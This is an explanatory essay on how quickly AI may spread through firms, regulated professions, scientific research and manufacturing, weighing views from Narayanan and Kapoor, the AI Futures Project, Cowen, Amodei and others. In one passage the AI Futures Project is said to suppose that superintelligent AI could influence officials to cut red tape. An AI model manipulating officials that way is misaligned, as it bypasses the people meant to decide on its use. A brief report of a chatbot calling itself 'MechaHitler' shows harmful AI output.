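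Firms have not been quick to reorganise around AI. McKinsey found that 89% of the organisations it surveyed in 2026 used AI somewhere, but only 46% had got past the pilot stage, the Tribune reports. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned their work around AI. AI companies also still send people to help customers. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to set up personalised advice on pesticides.

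Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that AI's economic impact lags behind its capabilities. Voice&Data's *AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that even if AI stopped improving, its economic impact could be much greater than it is now, "because it just takes time". Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that he attributed the lag to operational frictions in companies, uncertainty about regulation, and institutional inertia. Amodei nevertheless suggested that AI could help India's economy grow by 20 to 25% a year. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the technology company Infosys, replied that he would be happy with 10%. Drawing on India's experience with a digital identity system that has enrolled 1.4 billion people, Nilekani said that diffusion on that scale takes policy-making, negotiation with existing businesses and a great deal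 of trust-building.

### Hiring instead of installing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks steam engines may be the wrong comparison for forecasting AI adoption. New technologies take decades to fit into an economy, but an educated and enterprising immigrant can be at work within months or even weeks, because the immigrant finds the opportunities and nobody has to redesign anything first. If AI could show the same initiative, it might be adopted as quickly as people are hired. Byrnes wrote this in 2024 and thought that such AI would need a new kind of learning algorithm. The agents of 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, but at Bun an engineer still chose the project and supervised it.

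Clients can stop hiring illustrators in an evening, even though illustrators may take decades to learn everything that digital tools can do for them. The writer Gwern Branwen, for example, wanted ornamental capital letters for a website and had been asking artists about prices, expecting to spend thousands of dollars and wait months. Once image generators were good enough, Branwen stopped looking for an artist that same night. Branwen later used them to make ten letters for a Halloween design that visitors see for only a few hours a year, a job that would never have justified an artist's fee.

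That switch was very easy because Branwen could judge the letters at a glance, needed nobody's agreement, and risked only an ugly web page. A manager who replaces an accountant has to consider the colleagues who relied on that accountant, the auditors, and errors that might not show up for a year.

The comparison with immigrants can also support a slower forecast. One reader objected to Byrnes that most newcomers start with odd jobs rather than running an important desk at a bank. Licensing can delay even highly skilled immigrants. A surgeon trained abroad often has to repeat years of training before practising in the United States. If regulators treated AI the same way, it could take over illustration in weeks but wait years to perform surgery.

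New firms could avoid some of these problems. Steve Newman suggests in his Second Thoughts essay that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier technologies. He adds that start-ups might ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and then outcompete more cautious firms. A company that starts with AI workers has nothing old to replace, like the builders of new factories in David's account of electrification. But it still has to win customers, and in banking or medicine it needs a licence before it can serve them.

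### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes can have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will be abused. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models were rare, and none used the methods behind today's chatbots.

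"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly, because complex models can fail in ways that nobody anticipates. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was an excellent clue in old records, since doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but a warning is useless if it comes after the doctor has started treatment.

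The sepsis tool's flaws show that hospitals have good reason to be careful. The case is weaker evidence that hospitals are slow, since they were using the tool anyway.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its doctors. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing, without involving the hospital. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also doubts that distrust slows adoption much. In 2025 the chatbot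 on the social network X began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

The group cares most about three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If these organisations move quickly, AI could change the world dramatically while hospitals and courts are still deciding whether to adopt it.

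Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most of the uses counted in figures like these are harmless. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable AI can still be good at catching errors. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

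The 76% and 12% figures can't be measuring the same thing, probably because the surveys reached different doctors and asked different questions. Both figures are also old. But even the higher one describes doctors who consult AI and then make up their own minds. The doctor holds the licence and answers for any mistake, so the hospital and the regulator may never need to approve anything, which helps explain how AI assistance can spread so fast. If AI replaces the doctor and makes the decision itself, somebody else has to hold the licence and answer for its mistakes. In regulated professions, then, the AI Futures Project's evidence and Byrnes's comparison can't be combined into one argument for fast adoption, because professionals can bypass their institutions when AI assists them, but AI spreads like a newly hired worker only when it takes over the job.

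Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI assistance alone will always bring large gains. In competitive fields such as law, each side may use AI mainly to keep up with the other. If both parties to a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and won't decide the case any sooner.

The AI Futures Project thinks that superintelligent AI could help with the remaining obstacles too, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside it, so improving AI does not remove them. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous drawbacks of failing to modernise it have become obvious. AI could no doubt help design a replacement, but governments would still have to pay for it and all its users would have to switch without an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that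 their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Would slow sectors hold back the rest?

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI's abilities but expects a gradual transition. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) starts from what economists call the cost disease. When one part of the economy becomes more productive, its products get cheaper, and a growing share of spending goes to the parts that have not improved. Much spending already goes to government and to sectors that depend on subsidies, and Cowen expects both to adopt AI slowly or use it badly.

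A sector that doesn't improve can greatly slow the growth of the whole economy. If spending is at first split evenly between a sector whose productivity grows by 20% a year and one whose productivity never grows, and people always want the two products in the same proportions, total output grows by about 9% in the first year. By the eleventh year, the fast sector's product has become so cheap that it accounts for only about 14% of spending, and growth has fallen to 2.4%. The slowdown would be milder if people responded to lower prices by buying relatively more of the fast sector's product.

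Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which one weak worker can hold back everyone else. It is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 35% of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth, the success rate rises to 90%, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. Cowen therefore expects much of the extra intelligence of later models to be wasted when they work with people. In this example, though, AI more than doubles the success rate before it reaches that limit.

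Both arguments are much weaker if AI can do the work alone. Teaching and nursing have improved slowly because they take a teacher's or a nurse's time, which nobody has known how to replace. AI and robots that could do these jobs well would remove that cause. But parents and patients might not accept them, and the public bodies that pay for much of this work might not allow them. Competition puts much less pressure on a government department than on a shop, which has to adopt what its rivals have adopted.

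Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, although he expects it to spread faster than electricity did. After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be about 16% larger than one growing at 2%. Stackpole's article on McAfee's case for speed cites a similar estimate by Goldman Sachs, that AI will add 0.4 points to American growth. People can therefore disagree about how fast AI will spread and still expect about the same growth.

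### Which delays are choices?

Capability does most about the delays that consist of work, and least about those that consist of permission.

| Cause of delay | What capable AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Run on devices that users already own | Paying for data centres and power |
| Skills | Follow plain instructions and supply expertise | Checking the results |
| Reorganisation | Do the technical work several times as fast | Unwritten knowledge, and agreement among the people affected |
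| Regulation | Prepare evidence and applications | A decision to allow the use |
| Liability | Make fewer mistakes | Deciding who pays for the rest |
| Trust | Build up a good record | Time to see the record, and people who prefer a human |

Newman thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument rests on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety, however tempting the AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that their argument depends on this choice, since they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. But evidence that past societies were cautious can't show that future ones will be, especially if caution requires them to give up much more than it used to.

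By late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were criticising some of the delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do, and they reject the idea that superintelligence will simply remove these obstacles. But they also object to treating existing professions and procedures as fixed. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, they want to know whether researchers could test medicines faster and which institutions would have to change.

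We can sort these delays by whether they would remain if an AI were flawless and everyone knew it. Safety tests would be unnecessary, so better AI and better evidence should gradually shorten them. A rule that protects lawyers' fees would remain, as would a patient's wish to hear bad news from a person. Those delays will end only if the law or people's wishes change, and some of them are worth keeping.

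Illustration, software and much other office work could therefore change within a few years of AI being able to do it, while medicine and the courts wait for legislators and professional bodies. Regulators can also add new delays. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated high-speed trading seems to have played a part. Trading firms had adopted the technology with little difficulty, but after the crash regulators introduced more circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast, to give people time to work out what is happening.

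## Do physical experiments limit how fast new technologies arrive?

AI can now propose drugs, materials and gene-editing tools faster than laboratories can test them. More computers will speed up reading, calculating and designing, but they won't make cells grow, patients age or metal wear out any faster. Anyone who expects AI to bring a century of inventions in a decade therefore has to explain how researchers will get through the testing. The delay varies by field, from almost none in mathematics to the years a cancer researcher may wait to learn whether a treatment worked.

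### A ten-year drug programme

The arithmetic is the same as for a firm that reorganises around AI. If f is the share of a project's time spent on steps that nobody can hurry, and s is the speed-up of everything else, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of trials in patients and four years of choosing a target, designing a molecule and analysing data. Then f is 0.6. If AI does everything except the trials 100 times as fast, those four years shrink to about two weeks, but the programme still takes just over six years, which makes it 1.7 times as fast as before. Compared with that, AI that worked only ten times as fast would add about four months, and infinitely fast AI would save only another two weeks.

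If steps that stay at the old pace took up a fraction f of the original time, overall progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/f. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so those steps could have taken up no more than a tenth of the original time.

But the formula describes only how long one project takes, and the number that finish each year also depends on how many run at once. If companies ran ten times as many drug programmes side by side, each would still take six years, but from then on ten times as many drugs would finish testing every year. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* similarly argues that AI agents remove the limit on the number of researchers, so science can pursue many more questions at once. On this view, slow experiments delay the first results but do not necessarily lower the eventual rate. Running more projects at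 once requires enough laboratories and patients, and it helps less where each discovery depends on the one before.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* is more pessimistic. It imagines research as two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI automates only the summaries, people still have to do the pipetting before there is a new paper to summarise. The essay quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy concludes that partial automation brings "no acceleration at all", where acceleration means growth that keeps getting faster. Partial automation could still produce a single jump, such as the 1.7 in the drug example.

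### Ways to shorten the wait

Researchers can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. That time is roughly the number of rounds that must run in sequence, multiplied by the length of each round. Suppose the six years of trials consist of three years recruiting patients and three years following them, and AI does the other four years' work 100 times as fast.

| Way round | What it changes in the formula | Example | New total |
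|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.0 years |
| Fewer, better-chosen experiments | Less time in f, through fewer rounds | AI picks the right dose, which saves a one-year trial | 5.0 years |
| Parallel work | Less time in f, through overlapping rounds | Three times as many hospitals recruit patients | 4.0 years |
| Surrogate measures | Less time in f, through shorter rounds | A blood test after one year replaces survival after three | 4.0 years |
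| Simulation | Moves time out of f, so that s applies to it | A computer model replaces one year of testing | 5.1 years |
| Higher success rates | Nothing for a single drug | Twice as many drugs pass their trials | 6.0 years, but half as many programmes per approved drug |

Automated laboratories don't appear in the table because they affect the other four years. Treating all four years as thinking time was generous. If one of them is laboratory work that stays at the old pace, f is 0.7 and the programme takes seven years. Robots that did this work ten times as fast would reduce the total to 6.1 years.

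A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients, which could cut recruitment from three years to nine months. Combined with the one-year blood test, this would shorten the whole programme from ten years to 1.8, making it more than five times as fast.

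Surrogate measures are probably the riskiest of these shortcuts. In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers counted deaths in a trial published in 1989, patients on two of the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. AI might find better surrogates, but someone would still have to check them against what eventually happens to patients.

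Simulation has had one major success, in predicting the structures of proteins. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), determining one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, whereas a free database now holds 200 million structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold learned from the many structures laboratories had already measured. There is no comparable record of how new drugs affect the whole human body, and a protein's shape is only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know.

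### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

New vaccines have commonly taken ten years or more to develop. The fastest before 2020 was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, and AI could have saved less than two days on the design.

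The vaccines came quickly because companies and governments cut the waiting. They overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and they paid for production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They also ran very large trials during a pandemic. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill to compare the vaccinated with the rest, and the number of cases is roughly

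volunteers × infection rate × time

Pfizer and BioNTech's main Covid-19 vaccine trial had about 43,000 volunteers and needed about 160 cases, which it reached in under four months. If the disease had been one-tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or more than three years.

Dario Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the process took nine months to reach approval and could arguably have taken two. He also argues that much of the usual delay in medicine comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

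But COVID-19 was a favourable case. Infections were common, a vaccine's benefit shows within months, and governments were willing to pay for mistakes. Scientists had also worked on mRNA, the genetic material in these vaccines, for decades. Counting from 2020 omits that work and makes development look faster than it was, just as counting from the 2009 launch does for 4G mobile networks.

### What has happened to drugs designed with AI?

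Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced examples. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends lives.

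In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how often molecules discovered with AI had passed each stage of clinical trials. Between 80 and 90% passed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, compared with about half of drugs historically. About 40% passed the second, which tests whether a drug works. That was close to the usual rate, and only about ten molecules had got that far. If AI raised only the first-stage pass rate, from 52% to 85%, the chance that a drug entering trials would be approved would rise from about 8% to 13%. Companies would need around eight candidates per approved drug instead of thirteen, but each successful drug would take as long as before.

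Those results describe molecules designed years ago with weaker AI, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can design. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules under development. Even if better AI has made every one of them excellent, proving it will still take years.

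### How much faster are self-driving laboratories?

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the machines, runs it, analyses the data and updates its model before choosing again. Researchers use such systems to search for catalysts, improve chemical reactions and engineer proteins.

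*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected measurements of how much self-driving labs help. Its acceleration factor is the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6, and values ranged from 1.3 to 100.

Most of those comparisons were with experiments chosen at random, which is not how chemists work. The 1.3 comes from a test against human experts in which only temperature varied. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, and the algorithm needed ten. Another test had ten variables and compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists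 did. Acceleration also tended to be greater in problems with more variables, which makes sense, since a person can't reason about ten interacting settings the way they can about temperature alone.

The overall speed-up depends heavily on which comparison is used. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, researchers spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, but only 11.5% of the sessions involved it. If data collection stayed at the old pace and AI did everything else 100 times as fast, research would go 3.4 times as fast. If self-driving laboratories also made data collection 6 times as fast, research would go 18 times as fast. If they made it only 1.3 times as fast, research would go 4.4 times as fast.

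This calculation is rough because collecting data includes interviews and fieldwork, and because a share of working hours differs from a share of elapsed time, since a biologist can do other things while cells grow overnight. The acceleration factor also leaves out the time robots save by working faster or through the night. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own scenarios reach gains of up to 16 times in scientific output. The estimate for current technology is about two times in computational fields, while laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry.

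AI has also begun to improve laboratory methods. R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI’s value in the wet lab* mentions a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and the company Red Queen Bio improved a standard procedure for copying DNA so that it made 79 times as many successful copies from the same amount of starting material. A higher yield can save a laboratory from repeating failed attempts, though it doesn't make the procedure itself 79 times as fast. In March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that prices an experiment described in ordinary language and then runs it on the company's robots, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

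Most companies have yet to see much of this. When the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences organisation, asked 300 industry leaders where AI was delivering value, 54% named regulatory paperwork and 1% named the wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and living cells. Respondents probably chose one area each, since the answers seem to add up to no more than 100%. If so, only 1% think AI helps most in the laboratory, but others may still find it useful there.

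James Zou of Stanford says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal work is much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up ideas more than experiments, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found some sign of this. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may overrepresent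 keen users of AI.

Progress can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, one of which usually works. If AI gives it a hundred ideas of the same quality, about ten of them will work. With a perfect method of ranking them, the laboratory would find all ten using the same ten tests. With no way to rank them, it would still find about one. The value of extra ideas therefore depends heavily on how well AI or scientists can pick out the good ones before testing.

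Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells an example from *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry, asked Google's Co-Scientist how to attack a protein that drives many cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the target for the drug. Overnight, it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which Pertl's colleagues had never considered. Weeks later, Pertl ran the request again with the time and budget of a doctorate as limits, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

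In AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that extra output could even do harm, and compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any measure they know of was constant or slowing. The scientists surveyed in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) were more hopeful. 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though all of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The reason they gave most often was that AI would help them finish research tasks sooner, a gain that a slow experiment can cancel out.

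### Narayanan's speed limit

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why Narayanan expects the outside world to limit the speed of AI. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Narayanan adds that the consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. AIs that write research reports became useful sooner than AIs that shop, because a poor paragraph is easier to fix than a wrong purchase.

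Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses self-driving cars as its main example. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that loop took over two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable. Industry insiders kept underestimating how long it would take. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions they had made since 1960, and all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong.

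Cotra asked whether AI could avoid the limit by learning most of what it needs from games, code and simulations. She suggested that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. At a hundred cases a day, collecting them would take 100 days instead of 274 years, so the limit would hardly matter if skills carry over that well.

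Narayanan saw little sign of this at the time. He played rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot and let it go first, so he always won. One replied that he must be good at reading robot minds, missing that players are supposed to move at the same time, which is impossible in a chat. Cotra thought AI might lack only a few abilities, chiefly noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data, and that with both it might become reliable without vast experience of each job.

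The AI Futures Project similarly replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so learning to drive cannot inherently require two decades of practice. The group attributes the difference between people and AI to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. It sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than people, or stop at the human level. On this view, Narayanan measured how fast past AI learned, and forecasters should expect that speed to change.

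Learning from less practice can reduce the experiments needed to develop a technology, but it does less to reduce the testing needed to prove it safe. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, however little practice the car needed to learn to drive. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than eleven years to cover that distance. A thousand cars would take just over one year, but people would not want that many unproven cars on the road.

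A company could shorten this wait too by counting injuries instead of deaths. Americans suffer about sixty road injuries for every death, so the company would need only about four million miles without an injury, which the hundred cars could cover in ten weeks. This is a surrogate measure, with the usual risk that a car could avoid minor crashes and still be prone to rare, deadly ones. Teenagers need far less proof to get a licence, so the wait also depends on how much proof society asks for.

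Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiments to slow progress most when they involve people, as in drug testing or economic policy. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and that a sufficiently efficient learner might work out a lot about society from them. But conversations mostly show how people behave under existing conditions, so a government may still have to try a new tax to find out what it would do.

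### Why Amodei expects ten times and not a hundred

Amodei's essay, written in 2024, tries to work out how much a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve. He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
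- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some actions.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Even so, Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than long experiments. Scientists could also have made many of the discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

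The later history of CRISPR supports a lower figure. Researchers showed in 2012 that it could cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If AI had spotted the idea immediately in 1987, the path to that approval would have taken 11 years instead of 36, making it 3.3 times as fast. Those 11 years were spent largely on development and testing. Amodei would probably reply that AI would shorten them too, through better versions of the tool and treatments that need smaller trials.

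He doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment have a minimum delay and researchers rarely get everything right the first time. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both would mean speeding up progress at least a hundredfold, but the two guesses are compatible if the delay is fixed and the work can run in parallel. One year may be too short for even a few rounds of experiments, while five years leaves room for several, and millions of AI systems could plan a vast number of experiments in each round.

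A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to get around many of them over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mostly about how much of the waiting is avoidable, and neither side has much data on that. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI to scientists, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

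### From mathematics to molecular manufacturing

Fields differ enormously in how long they have to wait for an answer.

| Field | What researchers wait for | Typical length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer or a colleague to check the proof | Minutes to months |
| Software | Automated tests, then reports from users | Minutes to weeks |
| AI research | Training runs and free computing power | Hours to months |
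| Chemistry and materials | Reactions, then tests of wear and ageing | Hours to years |
| Cell and animal biology | Growth, disease and reproduction | Days to months |
| Medicine | Patients to recover, relapse or die | Months to decades |
| Molecular manufacturing | Each generation of tools to build the next | Unknown |

AI's results so far roughly follow this order. The Economist reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day. Hall finds no comparable acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology, partly because a computer can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does.

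AI research is a useful test because it involves no cells or patients. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive.

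According to the formula, if AI makes people's work twelve times as fast but progress only 1.9 times as fast, nearly half of the original time went to things AI had not sped up, such as waiting for training runs. This estimate is probably too high, because employees may overrate their own productivity, and the figure of twelve describes the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year in which most of the work used weaker ones. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Still, even in a field that runs almost entirely on computers, people feel that their productivity has risen much more than the pace of progress has.

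Materials science falls between the fields where experiments are fast and those where they are slow. A robot can make and measure a new alloy or battery chemistry in a day, but an airline or a carmaker also wants to know how it will hold up after ten years. Engineers speed up ageing with heat, vibration and repeated charging, but these tests are again surrogates for years of real use. A material for a phone case could therefore reach customers much sooner than one for a jet engine, even if both were discovered in the same week.

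Molecular manufacturing is the hardest technology to forecast, since nobody has built a working system. Development could be quick because physicists understand the forces between atoms well, so AI might simulate many designs accurately, and because reactions between molecules take a tiny fraction of a second. Making the tools would probably be the slowest step, because each generation of molecular machinery would have to build a more capable one. If that took 40 generations, the work would take about nine months at a week of building and testing per generation, more than three years at a month each, and twenty years at six months each. AI could reduce the number of generations through better designs, but nobody yet knows how many there would be or how long each would take.

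## How fast could factories, robots and power supply grow?

Once a new product has passed its tests, somebody still has to make it in large numbers. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories and robots could probably double about once a year using existing production methods. Manufacturers have matched that pace for single products, such as wartime aircraft, but no large economy has grown nearly that fast. Power supply would probably be the slowest essential input to expand.

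### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar discuss what could happen once AI can do people's thinking work. They describe an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this loop to start later than a similar one in AI research and to run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots.

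In the first stage, people still do the physical work while AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras so that AI could advise them in real time, and AI could reorganise whole factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together these factors give a 12-fold increase (2 × 3 × 2), which the paper rounds down to ten. Its summary says the increase could come within a few years. A tenfold increase over five years would mean growth of 58% a year, after which growth would slow because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

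The weakest assumption is that these gains multiply. The best firms are more productive partly because they already have better workers and equipment. A factory with twice as many people but the same machines would not make twice as much. Ten times the output would also take roughly ten times the steel and electricity. Davidson's earlier model, which held equipment and technology fixed, allowed only about a fourfold gain.

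In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of machines and buildings. If all of that output had been new machines and buildings, they could have duplicated their stock in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less. Nobody has observed a gain like that. The calculation also assumes that power stations, which need much more equipment per dollar of output, could keep up.

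The paper's other estimate, which carries less weight, starts with one humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. New factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour would bring it back to about one year. The estimate's weakest assumption is that robots' work would sell at today's wages. If robots became so common that their work sold for a tenth of that, a $100,000 robot would take more than four years to pay for itself, though robots would probably get cheaper too.

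Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in their main text, but "a few years" in one passage of the appendix. The world's most recent doubling of robots took six years. They also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes three, and the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would in theory become infinite after six years, but energy or materials would run out first.

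The third stage is molecular manufacturing. Small organisms can multiply quickly, with populations of some bacteria doubling in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the fastest that machines might eventually double. But a fruit fly makes only more fruit flies, from food that other organisms have already produced. The example shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that machines able to build a power station could copy themselves as quickly.

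### Counting the whole supply chain

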